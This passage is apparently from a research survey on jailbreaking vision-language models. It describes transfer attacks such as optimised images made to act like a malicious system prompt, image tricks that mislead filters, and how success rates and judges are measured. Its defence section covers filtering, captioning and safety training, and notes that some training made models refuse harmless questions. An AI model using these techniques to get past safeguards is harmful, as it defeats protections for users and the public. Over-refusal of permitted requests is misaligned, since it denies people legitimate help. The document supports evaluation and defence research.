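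The team attributes the poor results on frontier models to the small surrogate. In tests with open Qwen models, transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and worsened with a larger target. But the surrogates had only two and seven billion parameters, so the tests provide little evidence about attacks on models many times larger. Better refusal training or filters could also explain the results on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. No independent team appears to have published a replication of UltraBreak, and the attacks on newer models described below don't use it as a baseline.

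### Attacking only the vision encoder

UltraBreak optimises its image through a whole VLM, whereas *Jailbreak in pieces* (Shayegani et al., 2023) needed only the vision encoder. The optimised picture looked harmless, but its vectors could resemble those of a harmful phrase, a harmful picture, a picture of written text, or a picture combined with text.

This attack resembles a misdescription attack followed by a question about the false content, so it might transfer for the same reasons. However, according to a list of earlier work compiled by Schaeffer and colleagues, the attack targeted LLaVA and LLaMA-Adapter, which both use the public encoder CLIP. Its success doesn't show that the images would work on a model with an unknown encoder. A user who doesn't need to hide the harmful content could upload the harmful picture or text directly, so the optimised version is mainly useful for getting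 past image filters.

Yang, Wang and colleagues, in *Multi-Faceted Attack* (AAAI 2026), also attack the encoder but give the image a different job. They write a system prompt that permits harmful answers, then make the image's vectors resemble those of that text:

$$\max_x\ \cos\big(C(E(x)),\, u(s)\big).$$

Here $E$ is the vision encoder, $C$ the connector and $u(s)$ the vector for the malicious system prompt $s$. The image is meant to affect the language model like an instruction that overrides its real system prompt.

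The attack has two other parts besides the image. The typed prompt asks for two contrasting answers, which makes a harmful answer part of an apparently balanced task. The model also has to repeat a string of characters that misleads output filters. The team argues that ordinary refusal training helps the request for two answers succeed, because the reward models used may score a pair of answers above a refusal. In their tests, three reward models scored the pair higher in 57.5–97.5% of cases, depending on the reward model and which VLM wrote the answers.

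Human judges found that the complete attack succeeded 58.5% of the time across 17 models, and the paper reports 52.8% for the nine commercial ones. Commercial results ranged from 20.0% on GPT-4.1 to 90.0% on Grok-2-Vision. GPTFuzz, which uses only text, did better on three of the seven commercial models where both attacks ran, but never succeeded on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1-mini. The team attributes those failures to the filters, so the string aimed at filters could account for much of the complete attack's advantage.

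The team tested the parts separately on six open models. The image came from MiniGPT-4's encoder, so only the other five rows measure transfer.

| Model | No attack | Image only | Two-answer prompt only | Complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 32.5% | 90.0% | 72.5% | 100.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 17.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 77.5% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 25.0% | 85.0% | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 15.0% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
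| NVLM-D-72B | 5.0% | 47.5% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 10.0% | 17.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% |

Excluding MiniGPT-4, the image alone raised the average from 14.5% to 53.5%, which is substantial transfer if a harmless image wouldn't have done the same. The effect was smallest on Llama-3.2-Vision, where the complete attack did no better than the two-answer prompt. On Qwen-VL-Chat, combining the image and the prompt did much worse than using either alone.

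Yang and colleagues didn't run this ablation on any commercial model. They report that an image made on LLaVA-1.6 transferred to nine unseen models with a success rate of 44.3%, but that figure is for the complete attack. The 52.8% therefore shows that the combination can work on commercial models, but not whether the image was necessary.

### Closed models and feedback from the target

Lan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, isolate the image's effect on closed models. They first found that jailbreak images worked better when the surrogate and target came from the same model family, which they call "surrogate dependency". Their own attack optimises the image on three old open models (BLIP-2 and two versions of LLaVA-1.5) while varying how it is cropped, and shuffles the words of the typed request.

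| Version of the attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MM-SafetyBench image and question | 34.0% | 26.5% | 30.1% |
| Mosaic without image optimisation | 44.8% | 42.9% | 40.4% |
| Mosaic without word shuffling | 54.9% | 55.3% | 51.9% |
| Full Mosaic | 69.7% | 70.7% | 67.0% |

Mosaic's optimised pixels added 25–28 points on all three models, far more than UltraBreak gained on GPT-5. But Mosaic isn't a pure transfer attack, because it checks the target's answers over up to ten rounds and keeps the highest-scoring attempt. The same kind of judge guides the search and decides whether it succeeded, so some of the gain could come from finding answers that this judge overrates. The starting images also come from MM-SafetyBench and may already show part of the harmful request.

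*Jailbreak Connectivity*, the October 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, reports the newest results. The team finds two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that jailbreak the surrogate, then optimises a third point $x_c$ so that every image on the curve

$$\phi(u)=(1-u)^2x_1+2u(1-u)x_c+u^2x_2,\qquad 0\le u\le 1,$$

also works. On the open model Qwen3-VL-8B, all 21 images sampled from one such curve succeeded, compared with 12 of 21 on a straight line between the same endpoints. A successful image on this model therefore isn't always an isolated point, and the attacker can search the whole curve for images that transfer.

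To guide that search, the team trains two small classifiers on how the target responded to earlier jailbreak images. One predicts whether the target will refuse an image, and the other predicts whether an answer will be harmful. Without the refusal classifier, the success rate on InternVL3.5-8B fell from 70.0% to 39.3%.

With Qwen3-VL-8B as the surrogate, the attack succeeded 41.9% of the time on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17.3% and 19.7% for FigStep. The team didn't report how often the typed requests succeeded on these two models without an image. Plain requests succeeded only 5–6% of the time on three open models, so the image may well have had a large effect on GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but this is a guess because their refusal training is different.

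The method normally optimises an image for a particular request and answer, so these closed-model results also don't show that one image works for many requests. The team separately tested a universal image on 40 unseen requests. It succeeded on 34 with Qwen3-VL-8B, the model used to make it, and on 22 with InternVL3.5-8B. They didn't report a universal-image result on a closed model.

### Why the findings disagree

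The positive results are compatible with Schaeffer and colleagues' finding about ordinary optimised images, which the UltraBreak paper partly reproduces. UMK, an older attack that optimises an image and text together, succeeded 97.8% of the time on UltraBreak's surrogate but averaged 20.0% on the five other models. Plain requests succeeded twice as often on those models. The newer attacks that transfer also restrict the image, aim at different outputs or use feedback from the target.

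In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) give a reason why ordinary images fail. They optimised an image on LLaVA-1.5 and found that tiny changes to the model's weights stopped it from working, so there was little reason to expect it to work on a model with entirely different weights. As the optimisation continued, the image also came to depend more on fine detail and less on the broad shapes that carry most of a picture's meaning. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that optimising for longer didn't help, and it helps explain why UltraBreak smooths the image.

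FORCE counters both problems, but on three older open models it improved on ordinary optimisation by only 0.5 to 11 points. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, FORCE succeeded 66.1% of the time on InternVL3.5-8B and 74.6% on Gemma-3-12B, where plain requests succeeded about 5% of the time. If FORCE is only slightly better than ordinary optimisation here too, images made by ordinary optimisation should also transfer well, which would contradict Schaeffer and colleagues' findings. The two sets of experiments used different models, requests and numbers of attempts, and nobody has run the methods side by side on Schaeffer and colleagues' models.

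Making the image survive changes in position and scale may explain transfer better than the exact-words objective or the number of surrogates does. UltraBreak and Mosaic both do this, and Schaeffer and colleagues did not. The exact-words objective probably isn't the main obstacle, because Mosaic and *Jailbreak Connectivity* both use one and still report transfer, and in UltraBreak's ablation the restrictions helped about as much as the new loss. The number of surrogates isn't decisive either, since eight didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues, while UltraBreak used only one.

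The studies also differ in their typed text. Schaeffer and colleagues used plain harmful requests, while UltraBreak, the Multi-Faceted Attack and Mosaic all change the wording in ways that help the attacker. An image too weak to overcome a refusal by itself could still make a model comply if the text has already brought it close. On LLaVA-1.6, however, UltraBreak's text accounted for all of the attack's success.

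Strong refusals may explain why UltraBreak helped on small open models but not on GPT-5, though they weren't what kept Schaeffer and colleagues' images from transferring.

Loose scoring accounts for part of the earlier disagreement over the images in *Jailbreaking Attack against Multimodal Large Language Model* (Niu, Ren and colleagues, 2024). *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) shows how misleading a loose measure can be. Its universal images changed 66.4% of the answers of four open VLMs, but only 50 of 6,615 answers (0.8%) contained any trace of what the attacker wanted, and two contained the exact phrase. These aren't jailbreak rates, because the test used ordinary questions about pictures. UltraBreak's judge checked answers for harmful content, so this kind of loose scoring doesn't explain its results on AdvBench.

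### A test on current large models

Running UltraBreak on the models from Schaeffer and colleagues' study, with their requests and judge, would be the simplest way to connect the two sets of findings. If the image transferred, the new optimisation would explain the disagreement; otherwise, the models, the prompts or the scoring would. Adding the exact-words objective and the restrictions one at a time would show which change matters.

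To test current closed models, researchers would need to finish the image before sending anything to the target and allow one attempt per request. They would send each request as a plain question and in UltraBreak's wording. They would test each wording with no image, a blank image, an unrestricted optimised image, the final image, and a scrambled version of the final image with the same colours. The scrambled version would test whether the letter-like shapes matter. Human judges would check a sample of the answers for content that is harmful and useful.

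Such a test also needs far more than 50 requests. If the baseline is 25%, detecting a rise to 35% with 80% power takes about 330 requests per condition when each condition uses different requests. Reusing the same requests across conditions would usually reduce that number.

If jailbreak images clearly outperformed the blank and scrambled images when paired with plain questions, on models from several companies, that would show that universal jailbreak images transfer to large models. If they did so only with UltraBreak's wording, the image would be an aid to a text jailbreak. Repeating the test with surrogates ranging from a few billion parameters to the largest open VLMs would check the UltraBreak paper's explanation for the result on GPT-5. If that explanation is right, success should rise steadily with the surrogate's size.

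## What an attack success rate measures

It is tempting to rank attacks by their success rates, but the studies described so far counted very different things as success.

| Attack and target | Reported rate | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues' edited prompts on GPT-4V, in English | 99% | The answer names a real person, rightly or wrongly |
| M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Astra | 60% | The model's description is similar enough to its description of the goal image |
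| FigStep on six open models | 82.5% | At least one of five answers is prohibited |
| Visual cipher on Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.9% | At least one of five answers is clear and usable |
| UltraBreak on five open models | 71.1% | The answer provides the harmful content |

The first two rates don't measure dangerous help. The other three do, but the studies behind them used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken comparing such rates to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. They argue that two success rates are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and both measurements are accurate. Their examples come from text models, as does most research on scoring jailbreaks, but the same problems arise with images.

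### From non-refusal to usable harm

The loosest common rule counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by running eight attacks on three small open text models, with 50 requests from AdvBench. One attack, which translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by the refusal-phrase rule. It succeeded in only 4 (2.7%) when a language model checked for useful harmful content, and fell from first to last among the eight attacks. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 selected answers just translated the request back into English.

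The stricter check followed StrongREJECT, a scoring method that Souly and colleagues published in 2024. The judge decides whether the answer is a refusal ($r=1$) or not ($r=0$), then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. With $s$ and $c$ for those ratings, the score is

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}.$$

A refusal scores 0, and so does a reply that is neither specific nor convincing. An answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.625. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so the two ratings had to add up to at least 7.

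Other studies report the average score, which is not a success rate. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports that UltraBreak's average on AdvBench was 0.55 for Qwen-VL-Chat. That could mean about half the answers were excellent and the rest were refusals, or nearly all were mediocre. A high score also doesn't show that the answer is correct, because a model can be specific and convincing about a method that wouldn't work.

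No fixed formula converts results from one scoring rule to another. Nguyen and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human preferences, which counted 94 successes for the translation attack, compared with 4 under the StrongREJECT criteria. For an attack based on nested fictional scenes, the classifier counted no successes, compared with 56 under the StrongREJECT criteria.

### How reliable the judges are

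Gong and colleagues used human judges because they considered the automatic judges available at the time too unstable. Most later teams have used language models, which are much cheaper. Azulay and colleagues used three, which all gave the same label in 84.3% of 3,975 runs. In 332 of the 624 disagreements, or about 8% of all runs, at least one judge chose full compliance, the only label that counts as a success. The team took the majority label, or the least harmful one if there was no majority, which makes its success rates conservative.

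Two of the three judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also targets in the study. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models favour their own output when judging. This bias would distort comparisons between target models more than comparisons between text and images on the same target.

Judges can also agree with each other and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open text models had given to plain requests and to several attacks. It then compared four automatic judges with those labels on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier, a version of which the UltraBreak team used, was right as little as 45% of the time on answers from Llama-3.1-8B. For some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but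 usually disagreed with the human labels.

The study included only answers that a StrongREJECT classifier had already flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that any judge would get right. Its result therefore doesn't mean that automatic judges are wrong about half of all answers. It applies to the doubtful cases, which are the ones that determine a success rate. The paper gives contradictory figures for how many of the flagged answers were harmful. Its counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, but its percentages are 78% harmful and 22% harmless. It also reports fewer answers at each higher level of harm, so the counts are probably right and most of the flagged answers were harmless.

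Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors affect the result. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate for single attempts. Let TPR be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected success rate is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, an attack succeeds half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. The measured success rates can still be 60% and 46%, because the judge can make different errors on each model. The first rate results if it recognises 90% of successes and counts 30% of failures as successes. The second results if it recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes.

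The same thing can happen when the two conditions are text and images. Azulay and colleagues' judges disagreed most often over whether an answer was a misunderstanding or full compliance. Claude Haiku 4.5 misunderstood the picture code far more often than the code of made-up words, so the judges had many more chances to mistake a misunderstanding for compliance in the picture version. These mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap between the two versions, because the team used a conservative voting rule, but only human labels for both versions could show how much of the gap is real.

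### One attempt or the best of several

If every attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

The visual cipher succeeded on 15.1% of requests with one attempt on Claude Haiku 4.5. Five independent attempts at that rate would succeed on

$$1-(1-0.151)^5 = 55.9\%$$

of requests. The measured figure was 40.9%, or 65 requests out of 159 instead of the expected 89. The average success rate over all five attempts was slightly lower than on the first, at 13.5%, but even that would give 51.6%.

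The attempts are therefore correlated. A request that has failed once is more likely than average to fail again, probably because some requests are much harder than others. For example, the figures would fit if 48% of the requests had a 31% chance of success on each attempt and the other 52% had none. More attempts would then never raise the rate above 48%. Many other patterns would fit equally well, so the figures don't prove that any request would always fail, but 94 requests did fail on all five attempts, each of which used a newly drawn code.

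Extra attempts also change the apparent gap between text and images. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the picture code's success rate was 10.7 points higher than that of the code of made-up words with one attempt (15.1% against 4.4%) and 30.2 points higher with five. On Qwen3-VL-235B, the made-up words had the higher rate, by 7.5 points with one attempt (70.4% against 62.9%) but by only 0.6 points with five, because both rates were approaching the maximum. Extra attempts tend to widen gaps between low rates and narrow gaps between high ones, so a gap in percentage points is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

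The number of attempts can differ even within one table of results. Azulay and colleagues counted their riddle attack as successful if any combination of the candidate riddles worked. A request with four hidden concepts and three candidate riddles for each allows up to 81 attempts, compared with five for the cipher.

Chouldechova and colleagues describe a more extreme case from research on text models. A paper reported an 89% success rate for its own method, which varied the model's sampling settings and took the best of 392 answers per request. It reported 31% for GCG, based on a single answer per request. With 392 independent attempts, a request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

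Changing the number of attempts can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on the text model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for the nested-fiction attack. The rewriting attack had five parallel searches of up to five rounds each, while the fiction attack had one answer. When the team cut the rewriting attack to one search and allowed the fiction attack five answers, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16% and the fiction attack's rose to 66%.

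Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to flag a harmless answer. If a model never gives a harmful answer but the judge wrongly flags 5% of its answers, independently each time, the best-of-five success rate would be about 23%. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterward. The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

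### The rate without an attack

Researchers can express an attack's gain over the plain request in two ways. If $B$ is the success rate of the plain request and $A$ the rate under attack, the gain is $A-B$ in percentage points. As a share of the requests that failed without the attack, it is

$$g=\frac{A-B}{1-B}.$$

The two measures are easiest to compare on two of the MiniGPT-4 versions that Gong and colleagues tested.

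| Language model in MiniGPT-4 | Plain request | FigStep | Gain in points | Gain as a share of earlier failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B (weak refusals) | 83.4% | 85.2% | 1.8 | 10.8% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B (strong refusals) | 23.8% | 82.6% | 58.8 | 77.2% |

The two success rates under attack are nearly equal, but FigStep reversed about three quarters of the plain-form failures on the strong model and only about a tenth on the weak one. These are net figures, since some requests may have succeeded only in plain form. The plain-form failures include confused answers as well as refusals.

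Easy requests affect the share less than they affect the gain in points. Leaving out the three advice topics, where the Llama-2 version already answered most plain questions, raises the gain from 59 points to 72 but lowers the share only from 77% to 76%. However, the share becomes unreliable when few requests are left to overturn. On the Vicuna version, 10.8% is nine questions out of 83.

The meaning of a gain in success rate also depends on the baseline. On LLaVA-1.6, plain AdvBench requests succeeded 21.4% of the time and the full UltraBreak attack 92.9%, an increase of 71.5 points. But UltraBreak's reworded text succeeded 91.2% of the time without the image, so the image added only 1.7 points.

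A baseline also needs as many attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times to Llama 2 7B, with the randomness of its answers set high, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. An earlier study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, also with about 50 attempts, but compared it with a single attempt at the plain request. The two studies' judges weren't identical, so the five-point difference is approximate.

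Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect with a common default setting. Plain requests to Llama 2 never succeeded in a single attempt. With 100 attempts each, 50% of the requests succeeded by the StrongREJECT criteria and about 42% by the team's own informal reading.

### Requests that don't need the image

Some collections contain requests that a model has no good reason to refuse. In one set of 160 supposedly harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests about political activities. High success rates on such requests are weak evidence about safety. The UltraBreak team left out SafeBench's advice topics for a similar reason, so its SafeBench rates aren't comparable with Gong and colleagues' either.

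Another problem with tests of VLMs is that the typed text may already reveal the harmful request. *VLSBench* had an automatic judge rate four collections of image-and-text requests for harm, with and without the images. In every collection, fewer than 1% of the pairs were harmful only when the judge saw the image. For SafeBench, the judge flagged 54.8% of the pairs as harmful, and 54.4% of all pairs were also harmful from the text alone. A model can refuse such requests without looking at the image, so the test is weak evidence of whether it recognises harm in images.

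A judge that often misses harm in images would produce the same result, but a training experiment supports the paper's interpretation. Text-only safety training raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of safe answers on SafeBench from 50.6% to 96.4%, close to the 99.2% from training with images. On VLSBench's own 2,241 pairs, whose typed questions are harmless alone, the share was only 14.0% after text-only training and 21.3% after training with images. The criticism doesn't apply to Gong and colleagues' original FigStep results, because their typed message never mentions the harmful subject, while the SafeBench pairs used in *VLSBench* repeat the request in the text.

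An easy way to check for this problem is to run the benchmark without its images. *When Helpers Become Hazards* did this with 400 of its examples and found that models did worse, especially on the unsafe ones, which is the expected result if the images carry necessary information. Someone still has to read the answers. When *VLSBench* removed the images from 200 of its examples, Qwen2-VL-7B's refusals rose from 1% to 19.5%, but the model may have refused only because the image was missing.

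Benchmarks that do depend on the image often measure something other than jailbreaking. GPT-4o gave a safe answer to only 21.4% of the VLSBench pairs, but an answer could count as unsafe just because it didn't warn the user about a danger in the picture, so the other 78.6% is not an attack success rate in the sense used in the table at the start of this section.

### The model or the whole product

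A test with the provider's filters switched off measures how well the model itself refuses, while a test with them on measures the whole product. Balakrishnan and colleagues tested closed models with the filters off, but Gong and colleagues' results on GPT-4V include the effect of OpenAI's filter for text in images. Both kinds of test are legitimate, but the difference between their results doesn't show which attack is stronger.

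Filters can also make attack success rates differ between text and images, even if the model refuses both kinds of request equally well. If a filter reads only typed messages, requests in images will succeed more often. A filter that checks uploaded images but not typed text would have the opposite effect. A study can separate the effects of filters from those of refusal training only if it records whether the model or a filter stopped each request.

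### The minimum evidence for a claim about images

Nguyen and colleagues recommend testing unmodified requests with the same settings and number of attempts as the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target model and attack. A study claiming that images get past a model's refusals more easily than text needs both of these and several further measurements. At a minimum, it should report:

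- the success rate of the plain typed request, and of the attack's full wording typed out with an irrelevant image attached
- the rates for a single attempt and for all attempts, with the same number of attempts and the same sampling settings in every condition
- how many answers were refusals, misunderstandings, partial help and usable harmful help in each condition
- how often the judge's labels matched human ones, separately for the text and image versions
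- where the requests came from, the results for each topic, and a run without the image to check whether the typed part gives the request away
- the exact model version, the system prompt, which filters were on, and how the study counted blocked requests
- how many requests succeeded only as text, only as an image, in both forms and in neither

The last item matters because attacks with equal success rates can succeed on very different requests. If text and images each succeed on 40 of 100 requests, they may succeed on the same 40 or on two sets with no overlap. If the sets don't overlap, an attacker who tries both would succeed on 80.

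## Which defences stop these attacks

A developer can screen or change an image before the model sees it, train the model to refuse harmful images, or check the answer before the user sees it. Ye and colleagues similarly separate defences that act while a model is running from those that developers build in during training. Researchers disagree about which defences developers should rely on most. Gong and colleagues argue that filters around a model offer only temporary protection as long as the model doesn't recognise harm in images. Azulay and colleagues also want developers to include visual attacks in safety training, but they recommend output classifiers as well, because these can catch harmful answers without large changes to the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026) that the company had paused general release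 of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.

### Reading the image before the model does

The obvious defence against typographic images is to extract the text and screen it like a typed message. Gong and colleagues tried this on FigStep with EasyOCR, an open text-recognition program, which recognised the text in 89% of the images. But Llama-2-Chat, used as a harm classifier, flagged only 40% of the extracted text, and OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 30%. The main weakness was therefore in judging the text. FigStep's unfinished titles may look less harmful than direct requests. SafeBench also includes three advice topics that a harm classifier may have no reason to flag, so the flagging rates for plainly harmful requests were probably higher.

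An attacker can also make the text hard for the filter to read. Gong and colleagues rendered FigStep's text in almost the same colour as the background. According to an automatic judge, this version succeeded 64% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 (against 72% for ordinary FigStep), 68% on MiniGPT-4 (against 72%) and 52% on CogVLM (against 64%), so the models could still read most of the hidden text. On GPT-4V, which OpenAI protected with its own text filter, hiding the text raised the success rate from 34% to 52%. On GPT-4o, the rate rose from 48% to 56%, a difference of only four questions.

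A filter that extracts text from an image has to decode the image at least as well as the model does. Splitting the text into pieces, mirroring it or replacing words with symbols can defeat a simple text reader while a strong VLM still recovers the request. Text extraction also fails against a scene in which a banana stands in for a weapon, or against an adversarial image, because neither contains the request in writing.

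Another kind of filter flags statistically unusual inputs. Text strings optimised with GCG tend to look like gibberish, so a filter can detect them by their perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a sequence of tokens is under a model. Rando and colleagues calculated perplexity for Chameleon's image tokens. GCG strings raised the average perplexity of the prompt by 0.1 to 3.0. Jailbreak images lowered it by 1.1 to 1.3 compared with ordinary pictures, so a filter for high perplexity would let them through.

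### Replacing the image with a caption

If a model refuses typed requests more reliably than requests in images, turning the image into text might help. *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (Gou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces ECSO, a defence that does this without extra training. The VLM first answers as usual, then judges whether its own answer is harmful. If it judges the answer safe, the user receives it. Otherwise, the VLM writes a caption of the image that covers whatever the question asks about, and answers again using the caption instead of the image, with an added instruction to be harmless and ethical.

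The method relies on models being better at recognising harmful answers than at avoiding them. Gou and colleagues collected 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B and had five VLMs classify them. LLaVA classified its own answers correctly more than 95% of the time, with or without the image.

On eight scenarios from MM-SafetyBench, ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers from 48.1% to 90.3% for typographic images and from 48.8% to 86.4% for images that combined text with a generated picture. (The ECSO paper gives the starting averages as 31.7% and 32.1%, but these don't match its figures for the eight scenarios or the gain in its abstract.) For generated pictures alone, the share rose from 85.0% to 95.4%.

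Removing the image is only part of why ECSO works. The model gave harmless answers to just 81.9% of the same requests in typed form, a lower rate than with ECSO, and Gou and colleagues credit the added safety instruction for the difference. They also tested a version of ECSO that kept the image alongside the caption. On VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful typed questions with ordinary pictures, the model gave harmless answers 85.6% of the time with this version, 91.8% with full ECSO and about 20% with no defence. Most of the gain on VLSafe therefore came from the self-check, the caption and the instruction. Removing the image mattered more on MM-SafetyBench, where the image contains the harmful content.

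ECSO seldom interfered with ordinary use. The five VLMs wrongly flagged between 0% and 4.6% of their answers on three standard tests of ability, and they still answered the flagged questions using the caption. But ECSO requires at least two model runs for every request and four when the model flags its first answer. It also depends on the language model's refusals, so it offers less protection if the model would answer the same request as text.

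Captioning should help most when the model can put the harmful content into words, as it can with legible text. It may also help against an adversarial jailbreak image, since the model writes its final answer without the optimised pixels. But the model still receives those pixels during the self-check, and an image that makes it comply might also make it label the answer safe. Neither benchmark contains adversarial images, so the results don't show whether captioning works against them. Captioning doesn't protect against misdescription attacks, because the caption will contain the same false content.

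### Adding noise

Adding random noise or recompressing an image can disrupt the fine patterns in an adversarial image, but large letters remain readable. Gong and colleagues added heavy noise to FigStep's images. The attack's success rate stayed at 92% on LLaVA-1.5 and fell only from 90% to 86% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 76% on CogVLM. The noise also reduced correct answers to 30 ordinary questions from 24 to 22 on LLaVA-1.5, from 15 to 13 on MiniGPT-4 and from 26 to 25 on CogVLM.

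Noise doesn't simply cancel an optimised change either. Suppose that a small change $\delta$ to an image affects some internal score by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is the score's gradient. An attacker who can change each of $n$ pixel values by up to $\epsilon$ chooses the direction that helps for every value, so the effects add up to

$$\epsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

Independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ pushes in random directions, and its effects mostly cancel. Their sum has a standard deviation of

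$$\sigma\,\|g\|_2 .$$

If all the pixel values matter equally, the attacker's effect is $\epsilon\sqrt{n}/\sigma$ times as large as the typical effect of the noise. For a 512-by-512 colour image, $\sqrt{n}$ is about 887, so even noise with a standard deviation of 100 would typically have less than 1% of the effect of an optimised change of 16. This calculation exaggerates the attacker's advantage, because real encoders aren't linear and heavy noise can destroy a pattern that depends on exact pixel values. Noise is therefore most promising against fragile images like those that Lin and colleagues studied in *FORCE*. It should be less useful against M-Attack or UltraBreak, which optimise for patterns that survive cropping or resizing.

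### Teaching the model to refuse harmful images

If Gong and colleagues are right, developers should fix the model itself. *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost* (Zong, Bohdal and colleagues, 2024) introduced VLGuard, a training set for this purpose. It has 2,000 images and about 3,000 requests with answers written by GPT-4V. The 977 harmful images each have one request and an answer explaining the harm. The 1,023 safe images each have a harmless request for the model to answer and a harmful one for it to refuse.

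The team first tried removing the 247 harmful examples that an automatic classifier had found in LLaVA-1.5's ordinary training data. This helped only a little. The 7B model answered 22.5% of one set of harmful typed questions, down from 26.5%, while the original language model had answered only 9.5%. The team then trained LLaVA-1.5 on different safety data, usually mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples. The table shows results for the 7B model, where any answer without a standard refusal phrase counts as a successful attack.

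| Additional training | FigStep | Harmful images | Safe images, harmful requests | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 72.6% | 87.5% | 91.2% |
| Text-only safety data and ordinary data | 87.0% | 56.6% | 85.1% | not reported |
| VLGuard and ordinary data | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 80.8% |
| VLGuard alone | not reported | 0.0% | 0.5% | 41.6% |

The text-only data reduced successful attacks to zero on plain typed requests but hardly affected FigStep. VLGuard reduced FigStep's success rate to zero, even though the dataset was small and not built around that attack. This is strong evidence that LLaVA-1.5 needed image examples. Newer models may need them less. In Sansoterra and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-VL, training on text conflicts alone provided much of the protection against requests split between image and text.

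The last column covers questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Training on VLGuard alone made the model refuse most of them, and adding ordinary data largely corrected this. The effect on helpfulness also depends on the model. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5 remained helpful after VLGuard training but that InternVL2-8B became over-defensive and noticeably less helpful.

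*SPA-VL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a much larger dataset and a different kind of training. Each of its 100,788 examples contains an image, a question and two answers, and GPT-4V chose the more harmless and helpful answer. Training on these preferences reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's average attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench from 20.5% to 0.6% with one algorithm and 0.45% with another. Helpfulness scores also improved with more training data, so the model didn't become safe just by refusing everything.

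These results are weaker evidence about images than they seem. Before training, typed requests succeeded 34.5% of the time on this version of the test and typographic images 22.6%, so the images weren't helping the attacker. Judging from the percentages, each format was also tested on only 168 questions.

The quality of the bad examples also mattered. Using about 10,000 examples, the team trained the model on pairs of answers from the three safest models, the five least safe or all twelve. Typed requests that told the model to begin by agreeing succeeded 65% of the time after training on the safest models' answers, 61% with the least safe models' answers and 7% with answers from all twelve. The training apparently must include both good and bad answers for the model to learn the difference.

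Zhang and colleagues kept the vision encoder fixed and compared training the language model alone with training the connector too. With one algorithm, training both reduced the success rate of attacks combining pictures and text from 5.4% to 1.2%, or from about nine questions to two. With the other algorithm, training both raised the rate from 1.8% to 3.0%. This is too little evidence to show that the problem lies in the connector.

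### What the model learns from safety training

A model can score well on these tests by learning which wording usually goes with a refusal. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) found such a pattern in VLGuard in *Safety Mirage*, where more than 80% of the dataset's safe questions begin with the same common question word and another opening word appears only in harmful requests. They reworded harmful questions to begin with the "safe" word, allowing three attempts, and harmless questions to begin with the "harmful" one. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

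| Safety training | Harmful questions: attack success, original | Harmful questions: attack success, reworded | Harmless questions: refused, original | Harmless questions: refused, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 90.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| VLGuard, mixed into ordinary training | 0.2% | 55.0% | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| Unlearning | 1.3% | 10.2% | 1.3% | 7.6% |

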